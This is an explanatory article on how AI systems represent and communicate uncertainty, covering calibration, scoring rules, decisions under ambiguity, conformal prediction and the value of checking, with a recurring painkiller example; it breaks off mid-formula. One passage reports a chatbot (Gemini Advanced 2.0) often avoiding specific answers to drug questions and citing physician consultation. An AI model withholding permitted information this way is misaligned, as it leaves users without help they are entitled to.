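# How AI systems should represent, communicate and act on uncertainty, and how people interpret it

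## Basic concepts, and the path from a system's estimate to a person's action

AI systems are sometimes wrong, and the people who use them do better if they can tell when. Researchers study how a system can estimate its chance of error, how it can convey that estimate, and what people do with it. The field draws on statistics, decision theory and psychology. Much recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs that chatbots use to generate text piece by piece from patterns in training data.

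Researchers who wanted AI systems to be transparent used to ask mainly for explanations of particular outputs. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues argued in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2021) that an explanation may still leave a doctor or patient unable to judge whether the system has enough information about the case at hand. They proposed that developers also estimate and disclose uncertainty, provided that the estimate is accurate and people understand it, though a system can meet one of these conditions without the other.

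### Four steps, and how each can fail

Suppose a woman takes a prescribed tablet every day. One evening her back hurts, and she asks a chatbot whether she can also take an over-the-counter painkiller. It replies "probably". Health questions to chatbots are now common. The March edition of the *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health advice in the past year. The June edition put monthly users at 29%, up from about 17% two years earlier.

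The path from the system's estimate to her action has four steps. First, the system forms an internal estimate, say a 70% chance that the combination is safe for her. Second, it expresses that estimate as a word. Third, she interprets the word and forms her own estimate of the chance. Fourth, she takes the painkiller, leaves it in the packet, or rings a pharmacist.

Imagine that only the estimate goes wrong. In cases like hers the combination is safe seven times in ten, but the system's figure is 97%. The reply is "almost certainly", she reads it as something close to 97%, and she takes the painkiller, as most people would at those odds. Everything after the estimate worked, and she ran a 30% risk without knowing it. Now let the estimate be sound and the expression fail. The figure is 70%, the reply is "Yes, you can take these together", and she has no way to recover a doubt that the words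 left out. Or the reply is "probably", but she has noticed that this chatbot hedges everything, and she reads the word as a yes. Finally, she may read "probably" as 70%, quite correctly, and swallow the painkiller although a pharmacist would have picked up the phone. (Whether 70% is good enough depends on how bad an interaction would be and how much the relief is worth to her.)

A chatbot can produce the word "probably" without using an internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes two ways to measure an LLM's confidence. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is and accept its reply, such as "I'm 70% sure". Or they can read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. For a multiple-choice question, they read the probability of each answer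 letter. For an open question, they ask the model to judge its own answer and read the probability it assigns to "true". Studies consistently find that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the verbal reports do. So a model can contain information about its likely errors that does not appear in its text.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed people a question with an LLM's answer and explanation, asked how likely the answer was to be correct, and compared their estimates with the model's own probability. In the paper's illustration, the model's probability is 0.46 and the reader's estimate is 0.95. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This was a failure of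 both expression and interpretation, since the default text conveyed little of the model's doubt and readers took length as a sign of knowledge. The gap narrowed when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed.

Readers also cannot tell from the word "probably" whose doubt it expresses. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, follow one signal through an office assistant. An employee asks whether she can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor under the travel budget policy. The LLM's confidence in its draft answer first influences the LLM itself, then passes to the surrounding software, which can use it to hold the answer back or escalate. The employee finally sees a warning that the policy's coverage of contractors appears incomplete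 and that a human should review the case. This warning is about gaps in the documents, although the original signal was about the quality of a draft. Xia and colleagues therefore record, at each hand-over, what the signal is about, what decision it serves, whose uncertainty people take it to express, and who acts on it.

*Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* tested several chatbots on questions about drug treatment and interactions. One of them, Gemini Advanced 2.0, often avoided a specific answer and cited the risk of following a treatment without consulting a physician. Here too, a patient who gets such a reply cannot tell whether the model gave its answer a low probability of being correct or the developer had a cautious policy.

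An accurate estimate from an AI system may not lead to an accurate judgement by the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three LLMs that received the full scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used those same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that mostly relied on web searches or its own knowledge. Some information was lost before the models made any estimate. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out information that the model needed. The models' suggestions were also hard to use.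 They included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but only 34% of all the conditions suggested were correct. People could not pick out the correct ones, and their final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%. The trial scored answers and did not vary stated confidence, so it does not show how much it would have helped to express uncertainty in the right places.

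### Kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in outcomes that would remain even with more information of the same kind. Two patients of the same age, on the same doses and with the same test results, can react differently to the same pair of medicines. If the system has only those facts about each patient, some uncertainty will remain however many records it learns from. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI (2025)* gives a simpler example, in which an LLM is told to choose between A and B at random. Its choice is unpredictable even though the request leaves nothing out.

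Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For example, the training data may have contained few reports on this pair of medicines, or the woman may not have mentioned her dose. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* gives a similar example, in which a user asks about an economist without saying which one. The system can ask "Which economist?", and the answer "Adam Smith" may remove most of the uncertainty.

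Interpretive uncertainty can remain after the facts are known. Suppose the combination does no lasting damage but leaves many people foggy the next morning. Her doctor may consider that trivial compared with a night without pain, while she may regard it as exactly the harm she was asking about. No further data will settle which of them is interpreting "can I take these together" correctly. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) calls this uncertainty hermeneutic and defines it as uncertainty in which people can legitimately interpret the same situation in more than one way. Its main case is a physician whose patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that may point to domestic abuse. The physician has to decide whether to ask directly or put the suspicion in the record. The paper's claim that a percentage cannot properly express this kind of doubt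 is contested.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought on it and find that they conflict even in toy examples. Suppose a system has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, that a pair of medicines harms everyone or that it harms no one. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, it is at its maximum, since the two predict opposite outcomes. If it means the number of remaining hypotheses, it is close to its minimum. Another school defines it by how much training data lay near the case, so the two hypotheses alone don't determine how high it is. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of a wide range of methods in which the estimates of the two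 almost coincided, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

Conversation further blurs the line between reducible and irreducible doubt. Doubt about the woman's missing dose is irreducible if the system has to answer the question as typed, but reducible if it can ask her. Doubt that seems reducible can also turn out not to be, when a system looks for more information and the information does not help. For a chatbot, the label therefore matters less than what anyone could do next to reduce the doubt.

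### Calibration and discrimination

People often confuse two good qualities a system's confidence can have, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that three quarters of all claims given 75% turn out true. Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters call sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the simple example of a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. This system has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

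The table extends their example to ten pairs of medicines, six of them safe. Each forecaster states the chance that a pair is safe.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the six safe pairs | Forecasts for the four unsafe pairs | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% for all six | 60% for all four | Perfect | None | 0.24 |
| Inflated | 95% for all six | 85% for all four | Poor | Perfect | 0.29 |
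| Graded | 80% for four, 40% for two | 80% for one, 40% for three | Perfect | Moderate | 0.20 |

The Constant forecaster's confidence matches its average accuracy, but it is useless for judging a particular pair. This is a concern with medicines. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of studies on models of the ChatGPT-4 generation, reports one test in which ChatGPT-4 got 83.77% of dosage recommendations right, with accuracy that varied across diseases and organ systems. A stated confidence of 84% on every reply would have been calibrated over the whole test but would have hidden all of that variation.

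The Inflated forecaster looks worse but is easier to repair. Its 85% always means "unsafe", so anyone who keeps a record of outcomes can convert its figures into well-calibrated ones. Relabelling the Constant forecaster's figures would not help, because they contain no information about individual pairs. Until someone makes the conversion, though, poor calibration does harm. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a cancer-screening system that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates its chance of error at above 5%. If it is underconfident, it wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right. If it is overconfident, patients get needless treatment or miss treatment they need.

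A common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. On the safe and unsafe pairs above, the Constant forecaster scores 0.5, the Inflated one 1.0 and the Graded one 0.71. Yona and colleagues report that published results for LLMs on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, even a well-calibrated system with a 25% error rate has to withhold many correct answers to bring its errors down to 5% by declining doubtful questions. It withholds 52% of them if its discrimination is 0.71, and about 28% if it is 0.85.

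### The Brier score

The last column of the table gives the Brier score, a single grade that depends on both properties. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. A 70% forecast that the combination is safe scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it proves safe and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many cases.

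Squaring the gap makes honesty pay. Let the true chance be *p* and the reported chance *q*. The expected cost is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot influence *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The remaining part is zero when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction. If the true chance is 70%, a report of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. An overconfident report of 90% and an underconfident report of 50% both average 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, because each is 20 percentage points from the true chance.

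Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Some plausible alternatives lack it. If the penalty were the absolute error instead of the squared error, then for events that happen 70% of the time, a report of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a report of 100% only 0.30. A system trained on that score would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier score rewards a forecaster for reporting their best estimate, which may be wrong. If a system's internal estimate is 90% and the true chance is 70%, the system expects its best score from reporting 90%. Yona and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction between reporting an estimate faithfully and having an accurate one. Under what they call faithful uncertainty, a model's wording must match its internal confidence in each answer, so that "I am uncertain" signals that the model might well give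 a conflicting answer if asked again. This would fix the step where the model expresses its confidence, but only better knowledge would remove the errors it makes with full internal confidence.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a source whose reliability is uncertain, while reliance is what the person does with the source's advice. KFF's March poll measured both. Of the adults who had used AI for advice on their physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, and 58% had later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so some people evidently trust a chatbot and check anyway. Among adults who had not used AI this way, 18% trusted it that much, though we cannot tell from a single poll whether using AI builds trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

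More trust in a system does not always lead to better decisions, although developers sometimes speak as if it were the aim. Suppose the woman follows the Graded forecaster in the table, going ahead when it gives 80% and holding back when it gives 40%. She takes five of the ten pairs, and four of those are safe. If an advertising campaign raises her trust until she also goes ahead at 40%, she takes five more pairs, two safe and three unsafe. If a scandal destroys her trust, she takes none, and misses the four safe pairs as well as the unsafe one. Both changes make her reliance worse because it no longer follows the quality of the advice from case to case. In this vocabulary, overreliance means following advice when it is wrong.

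Bhatt and colleagues likewise write that uncertainty estimates should support "appropriate trust, rather than blindly enhancing trust". They also warn that an estimate can change people's trust without informing them. Whatever the figure is, some users take its presence as a sign that the developers are sincere, while others trust the system less because it expresses doubt.

### The forms that uncertainty can take

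The chatbot's "probably" was one choice among many. Bhatt and colleagues refer to a scheme with nine levels of precision, which runs from an explicit denial that any uncertainty exists to a full probability distribution. A conversational system has further options, since it can put a question to the user or decline to answer. In the medicine case the main forms would look like this:

- a number: "There is a 70% chance that this combination is safe for you."
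- a range: "The chance is between 55% and 80%."
- a set of answers: "Either safe, or safe only at a lower dose." When a method builds the list to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, statisticians call it a prediction set.
- a word or phrase: "probably", or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but I think so".
- a picture: a grid of a hundred small figures, thirty of them in a darker colour.
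- a question: "What dose do you take, and do you have any kidney problems?"
- a refusal: "I can't answer that. Please ask a pharmacist."

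## Representing uncertainty so that it can guide a choice

Whether the woman with the sore back should take the painkiller depends on what she stands to gain or lose as well as on the probability that it is safe. Expected utility theory combines the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends (instrumental rationality). A decision maker gives each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility) and each possible state of the world a probability, then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

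### A probability and a threshold

Suppose that leaving the tablet in the packet is worth 0 to her. Taking it gains 1 if the combination is safe and loses 20 if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that it is safe, taking it has an expected value of

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 20 = 21*p* − 20.

This is positive only if *p* exceeds 20/21, or about 95.2%. At 90% the expected value is −1.1, so "90% safe" is a reason for her to abstain, even though it sounds encouraging.

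Her neighbour takes the same tablets but is in much worse pain, so relief is worth 5 to him. His expected value is 25*p* − 20, so his threshold is 80%. At 90% he should take the painkiller, with an expected gain of 2.5. In general, someone who stands to gain *g* or lose *l* should act when *p* is above *l*/(*g* + *l*).

Suppose the chatbot doesn't give the probability and just replies "yes, take it" whenever its estimate is 90% or more. The developer has then decided for every user that a bad interaction is exactly nine times as bad as relief is good. This cut-off gives the neighbour the right advice but the woman the wrong advice. If the developer raises it to 95.2%, she gets the right advice, but he lies awake in pain. No single cut-off suits both. Giving the probability would let each of them apply their own threshold, provided that they read it as intended (listeners differ a good deal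 over a word like "probably"). Where everyone's stakes are similar, for example when an interaction would be fatal, giving only a verdict does less harm.

The threshold also determines which errors in the estimate matter. If the system estimates 70% when the true chance is 90%, the woman abstains, as she would if she knew the true chance. If it estimates 96% when the true chance is 94%, she takes the painkiller and loses only 0.26 on average. The most harmful errors are large ones that cross the threshold. If the estimate is 97% and the true chance is 70%, she expects to gain 0.37 but loses 5.3 on average.

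Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, generalises this by proving that an agent who cares only about average utility needs only the probabilities its observations imply for each possible state. Real systems have only approximate probabilities, and for these he gives a weaker result. If the forecasts are calibrated, treating them as the true probabilities is the best policy for anyone who sees only the forecasts. This holds for both the woman's stakes and the neighbour's, and their average results will match what the forecasts led them to expect.

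The result is about averages over everyone who receives the same forecast. Suppose the system gives 90% to a group in which half have healthy kidneys and half have impaired ones. The combination is safe for 99% of the first half and 81% of the second, so the forecast is calibrated. With the woman's stakes, everyone who hears 90% should abstain and so gets 0. A system that asked about kidney health could have told the healthy half to go ahead, for an expected gain of 0.79 each.

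### When the evidence does not fix a probability

This assumes that someone can supply *p*. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), separated risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Decision theorists now usually use the term ambiguity when the evidence does not determine a single probability. If pharmacists have dispensed the two medicines together for decades, the woman faces something close to risk. If one of them is new, the evidence may fit any chance of safety between 94% and 99%, a range that contains her threshold.

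In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that when people have only a range of probabilities, many reasonable people do not choose as if they had picked one number from it, and do not want to. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

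| Bet wins if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| red | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| black or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| red or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because in each case they know the odds of the bet they choose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that no single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that black is more likely than red. The second implies that "red or yellow" is more likely than "black or yellow", and since yellow is in both bets, red must be more likely than black.

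The choices break the "sure-thing principle", on which Leonard Savage built expected utility theory. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a win on yellow added to each, so the preference ought to stay the same. The survey *Decision under Uncertainty* (2019) describes a version with two urns, one of known and one of unknown composition, and notes that later experiments confirmed the preference for betting on the known urn.

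Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this behaviour a formal theory. Their decision maker has a set *C* of probability distributions in place of one, and values an option *f* by its worst expected utility over the set:

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

She then picks the option with the highest *V*, which is why the rule is called maxmin. For the urn, the last column of the table gives the relevant chances, and the rule reproduces both of Ellsberg's choices. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

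Another rule, which also goes back to Savage, is to minimise the largest possible regret. The regret of an option, under a given probability, is how far its expected value falls short of the best option's. The two rules give the woman opposite advice:

| | Expected value if *p* = 0.94 | Expected value if *p* = 0.99 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the painkiller | −0.26 | 0.79 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
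| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

Under maxmin she leaves the painkiller, because her worst case is 0 if she leaves it and −0.26 if she takes it. Under minimax regret she takes it, because the most she could regret is 0.26 if she takes it and 0.79 if she leaves it. So two cautious people with the same evidence and stakes can disagree, depending on whether they fear a bad result or a missed benefit.

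The range makes no difference to the neighbour, because his threshold is 80% and taking the painkiller is better for him at every value between 94% and 99%. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if it maximises the worst case. By the first standard, the neighbour should take the painkiller, but the woman's evidence does not settle her choice. An assistant that knew her stakes could tell her this, which would be more useful than giving her the range alone.

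### The Bayesian objection and the replies to it

Bayesians, who represent every doubt by probabilities, will object that both rules use only the ends of the range. If the woman thinks all values between 94% and 99% are equally plausible, her overall chance of safety is 96.5%, and taking the painkiller has an expected value of about 0.27. If she considers only the two end points, abstaining is the better choice only if she puts more than three quarters of her belief on 94%. Under maxmin, she abstains even if she thinks 94% is a remote possibility.

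The usual reply is that she has no basis for these weights, since assuming that all values are equally plausible for a new drug goes beyond the evidence. But the ends of the range are no less arbitrary, which weakens this reply. Someone has to choose them too, and moving the lower end from 94% to 95.3% is enough to reverse the maxmin advice.

Simeone shows how to use data to choose the range, by building it around an observed frequency and making it wide enough to contain the true chance with a stated probability. For two outcomes and 95% confidence, his range extends √(2.19/*n*) above and below the observed frequency, where *n* is the number of records. If 96.5% of about 3,500 comparable patients took the combination safely, the range is roughly 94% to 99%. For the action that maxmin selects, the lowest expected value over such a range exceeds the true one in at most 5% of datasets. By contrast,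 an expected value calculated directly from the observed frequency is too high about half the time in large samples. But at the same observed frequency, it would take nearly 14,000 records to raise the bottom of the range above the woman's threshold.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise a different objection, that maxmin leads to absurd behaviour when choices are made in sequence. In the urn example, suppose a woman who follows maxmin must choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". She picks "red or yellow", which wins with a chance of 2/3 whatever the mixture. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, the ball is black or red, and the chance of black is now anywhere between 1/3 and 1. Black has the better worst case, so she would switch to "black or yellow". But judged from the start, that bet has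 a worst-case chance of only 1/3, so by her own standard she does better to refuse the information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would find such aversion to information irrational. They attribute the choices people make in Ellsberg's examples to a misplaced habit, in which people who are rightly wary of bets that an opponent may have rigged stay wary even when nobody has rigged the odds.

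Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the woman wants to avoid changing her mind later, not to avoid the information. If she could commit herself at the start to "red or yellow", she would be just as happy to hear the colour as not. Siniscalchi argues that anyone who allows for every attitude to ambiguity must give up one of two attractive properties: judging each later choice only by what can still happen, or always being willing to carry out one's original plan. In his view, no principle of rationality determines which to keep.

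This defends the consistency of a person who, like Ellsberg's subjects, prefers known odds to unknown ones. It is a weaker defence of an assistant, which can ask about doses and kidney function and should not have a reason to avoid the answers. An engineer could remove that reason by fixing the assistant's plan in advance, as Siniscalchi's argument would allow, but the assistant would then sometimes carry out a choice that it would reject if it were deciding again from that point.

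Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret aside. The standard complaint against it is that adding an option nobody picks can change the choice between the others. For example, the woman might have a third option, a remedy that gains 14 for people for whom the combination is unsafe and loses 0.25 for everyone else. Its expected value is about 0.61 if *p* is 0.94 and −0.11 if *p* is 0.99. The largest regret from taking the painkiller rises from 0.26 to 0.87, because the remedy would have been much better at 94%. The largest regret from abstaining stays at 0.79, and the remedy's is 0.90. She now abstains instead of taking the painkiller, even though she doesn't choose the remedy. The example is artificial, but adding an option would never make a Bayesian reverse her ranking of the first two.

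Nehring (2016) accepts such reversals. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown that Ellsberg's choices are rational. He argues that a rational chooser facing ambiguity aims for robustness, and that what counts as robust legitimately depends on the other options available.

A Bayesian can also use the range, although only the average chance matters to her for a single choice made now. *Decision under Uncertainty* mentions a Bayesian answer to the objection that a single probability hides how much evidence supports it. The answer is that new observations can change two equal probabilities by different amounts. A 96.5% chance based on thousands of records will hardly change, while one based on a dozen may soon fall below the woman's threshold. This difference matters if she can check before acting.

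### Conformal prediction, step by step

A system can also present a prediction set, a set of possible answers, instead of probabilities. Conformal prediction builds such sets using any model that can score possible answers. For example, the possible answers might be "safe", "safe only at a lower dose" and "unsafe", and the target might be for the set to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

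1. Collect 99 past cases in which the true answer is known and which played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, compute an error score that is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, compute the score that each possible answer would have if it were true, and keep every answer that scores no more than the cut-off. If the model gives 65% to "safe", 25% to "safe only at a lower dose" and 10% to "unsafe", the scores are 0.35, 0.75 and 0.90. The set contains the first two answers.

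This works because, if nothing sets the new patient's case apart, its score for the true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the ninety smallest, and the set contains the true answer in exactly those cases. (Ties can only raise the chance.) By the same reasoning, eight calibration cases are too few for a 90% target, because even the largest score is too low a cut-off and the set has to list every answer.

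In symbols, if *Y* is the true answer, *X* what the system knows about the case, *C*(*X*) the set and *α* the permitted rate of misses, the guarantee is

Pr[*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)] ≥ 1 − *α*.

It holds however poor the model is. A poor model pays in longer lists, and a useless one may list nearly everything.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. This assumption fails if the drug's formula changes, or if the new patients are older than the calibration patients. It would also fail if a developer calibrated a chatbot on complete case descriptions written by doctors and then released it to the public, whose messages are often incomplete, as they were in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

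Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over people. Suppose that 900 of a thousand users have healthy kidneys and 100 have impaired kidneys. If the sets contain the true answer for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but most patients with impaired kidneys get a set that omits the true answer. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With one particular sample of 99, long-run coverage will typically be about three percentage points above or below 90%.

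Ideally, a guarantee would hold for each person given everything the system knows about them, but *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that no method can provide this from a finite sample. Developers can obtain guarantees for groups they name beforehand, such as people with kidney disease, but these still hold only on average within each group.

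The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets a system gives, so it may not hold for the particular set a user sees. Suppose a hundred people ask a system whether a combination is safe. It gives 80 of them the set "safe or unsafe", which cannot be wrong, and 20 of them the set "safe". With 90% coverage, ten of the hundred sets can be wrong, and all ten may be among those 20. In that case, half the people who are told "safe" have asked about an unsafe combination.

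### From a prediction set to an action

A list of possible answers does not tell the user what to do. Kiyani and colleagues found that such a list is the right kind of information for people who want to secure a good result with high probability. Such a person fixes a risk level *α* and judges each action by the utility it reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − *α*, a quantity known in finance as value at risk. She should find each action's worst outcome across the listed answers and choose the action whose worst outcome is best.

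Suppose the woman can also take half a tablet, which relieves less pain and is worth 0.5 whether the full dose or only a lower dose is safe. If her set contains both of those answers, the worst result is −20 for a whole tablet, 0.5 for half a tablet and 0 for none, so she takes half. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for any *α* below one half, when the set is all she knows, choosing the option with the best worst result is the best policy against the least favourable distribution that the coverage guarantee allows.

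They also prove a more surprising result. Someone who knew the full distribution could do no better by this standard, on average over cases, than someone who acted on a well-designed set. The catch is in "well-designed", because the best set depends on the user's utilities. A set built for the neighbour need not be the best one for the woman. The choice of stakes that a verdict makes openly can therefore also slip in through the design of a set, unless the system learns each user's stakes first. (Whether people in fact decide better when they see a set is a matter for trials.)

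This kind of caution also ignores whatever happens outside the set. Suppose that the chance of safety is 90%, and that the woman's 90% set contains only "safe". The worst outcome in the set is then a gain of 1, so she takes a whole tablet. We saw that the expected value of doing so is −1.1, so a policy designed for risk-averse people leads her to take a gamble that a risk-neutral person would refuse. She would do the same if the loss were 20,000.

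Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, repair this by counting the losses outside the set as well. For each action, let *L*ᵢₙ be the largest loss if the true answer is in the set and *L*ₒᵤₜ the largest loss if it isn't. The worst expected loss compatible with the coverage is

*L*ᵢₙ + *α* × max(*L*ₒᵤₜ − *L*ᵢₙ, 0).

The loss from each choice is its shortfall from the best result, a gain of 1. Taking the tablet has a loss of 0 if it is safe and 21 if it isn't, while leaving it has a loss of 1 either way. With the set "safe" and *α* at 10%, taking it scores 0 + 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 and leaving it scores 1, so she leaves it. She would take it only if *α* were below 1/21, which means coverage above 95.2%, her original threshold. The derivation assumes that the coverage holds for every kind of patient, which Wang and Dobriban acknowledge is not possible in general.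 But they report that with ordinary sets their method made fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives on tasks including medical diagnosis, especially where errors outside the set led to large losses.

Simeone discusses a stricter standard for people who care about how bad the failures are. It uses an action's average utility over the worst fraction *α* of cases, called the conditional value at risk. At a 97% chance of safety and with *α* = 10%, the woman's worst cases are the 3% in which she loses 20 and another 7% in which she gains 1, which average −5.3. She therefore abstains, whereas she would act under the expected-value rule.

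All these rules assume that her choice does not affect the true answer, but whether her back still hurts tomorrow depends partly on what she takes tonight. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions (2026)* extends the approach of Kiyani and colleagues to such cases by constructing a separate set of likely outcomes for each action. She would compare the worst outcome in the set for taking the tablet with the worst in the set for not taking it.

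A separate guarantee for each action would also help the twenty people who were told "safe". Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, point out that a policy can look safe on average because its low-risk decisions offset the failures of its high-risk ones. They require the guarantee to hold within each group of people who receive the same advice. With a 90% target, the expected number of failures among the twenty who take the painkiller would then be at most two. This is hard to achieve because the sets determine who receives which advice, so changing the sets changes the groups. Zhu and colleagues give an algorithm for a finite list of actions. On two real-world datasets, it had a much lower rate of misses for each action than earlier methods, with competitive utility. Each guarantee is still an average over everyone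 who receives that advice, so the failure rate may be higher among people with poor kidney function.

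## Planning when a system can ask, check, defer or stop

So far, the woman with the sore back has had to choose using only the evidence in front of her, but she could also ring a pharmacist first. The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves when you can learn something before deciding. Her payoffs are enough to calculate it. If she takes the tablet, she gains 1 if the combination is safe and loses 20 if it isn't, and if she leaves it, she gets 0.

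### What a check is worth

Suppose the pharmacist is always right. If she calls, she takes the painkiller exactly when it is safe, which has an expected value of *p*. Without the call, her best expected value is the larger of 21*p* − 20, from taking it, and 0, from not taking it. At 94% she would not have taken it, so the call adds 0.94. At 99% she would have taken it for an expected value of 0.79, so the call adds only 0.20. At 99.9% the call adds 0.02. If the time and discomfort of calling reduce the value by 0.1, she should call at 94% and 99% but not at 99.9%.

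Her neighbour, who gains 5 from relief, would take the painkiller at 94% without hesitating. The call is still worth 1.2 to him, more than it is to her, because it removes a 6% chance of losing 20. So someone who has already decided can have more reason to check than someone who is undecided.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose this one reports "safe" in 95% of safe cases and in 20% of unsafe ones. Starting from 94%, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the combination is safe after a "safe" report:

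(0.94 × 0.95) / (0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.20) = 0.893 / 0.905 ≈ 0.987.

That is above her threshold of 95.2%, so she takes the painkiller. An "unsafe" report lowers the chance to 49.5%, so she does not take it. The check is worth 0.893 × 1 − 0.012 × 20, or about 0.65.

| Chance of safety before checking | Best expected value without a check | Worth of a perfect check | Worth of the fallible check |
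|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 94% | 0 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

The fallible check doesn't help in the first and last rows because no report could change what she does. A "safe" report raises the chance from 50% to only 83%, so she still abstains, and an "unsafe" report lowers it from 99.9% to only 98.4%, so she still goes ahead. A chatbot that recommended this check whenever it was most unsure would recommend it at 50%, where the result can't affect her decision.

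### Planning over several steps

Suppose the report was "unsafe", so she puts the chance that the painkiller is safe at 49.5%, and she can consult other pharmacists who have the same error rates and err independently. Asking just one more is worth nothing, because a "safe" report would only bring the chance back to 82%, which is too low for her to take the painkiller. But if she asks three and all of them say "safe", the chance rises to 99.1%. Planning to ask all three and take the painkiller only if they all say "safe" is worth about 0.34, before subtracting the cost of the calls. If she judged each call separately, she would give up too early because the first call alone would seem worthless.

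The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has four ingredients:

- states, which the agent cannot see directly (here "safe" and "unsafe");
- actions, which may change the state and bring rewards or losses (take the painkiller, leave it, ask);
- observations, which give evidence about the state (the reports);
- a belief, which is a probability for each state given everything the agent has done and observed.

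After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the agent updates its belief *b* to

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

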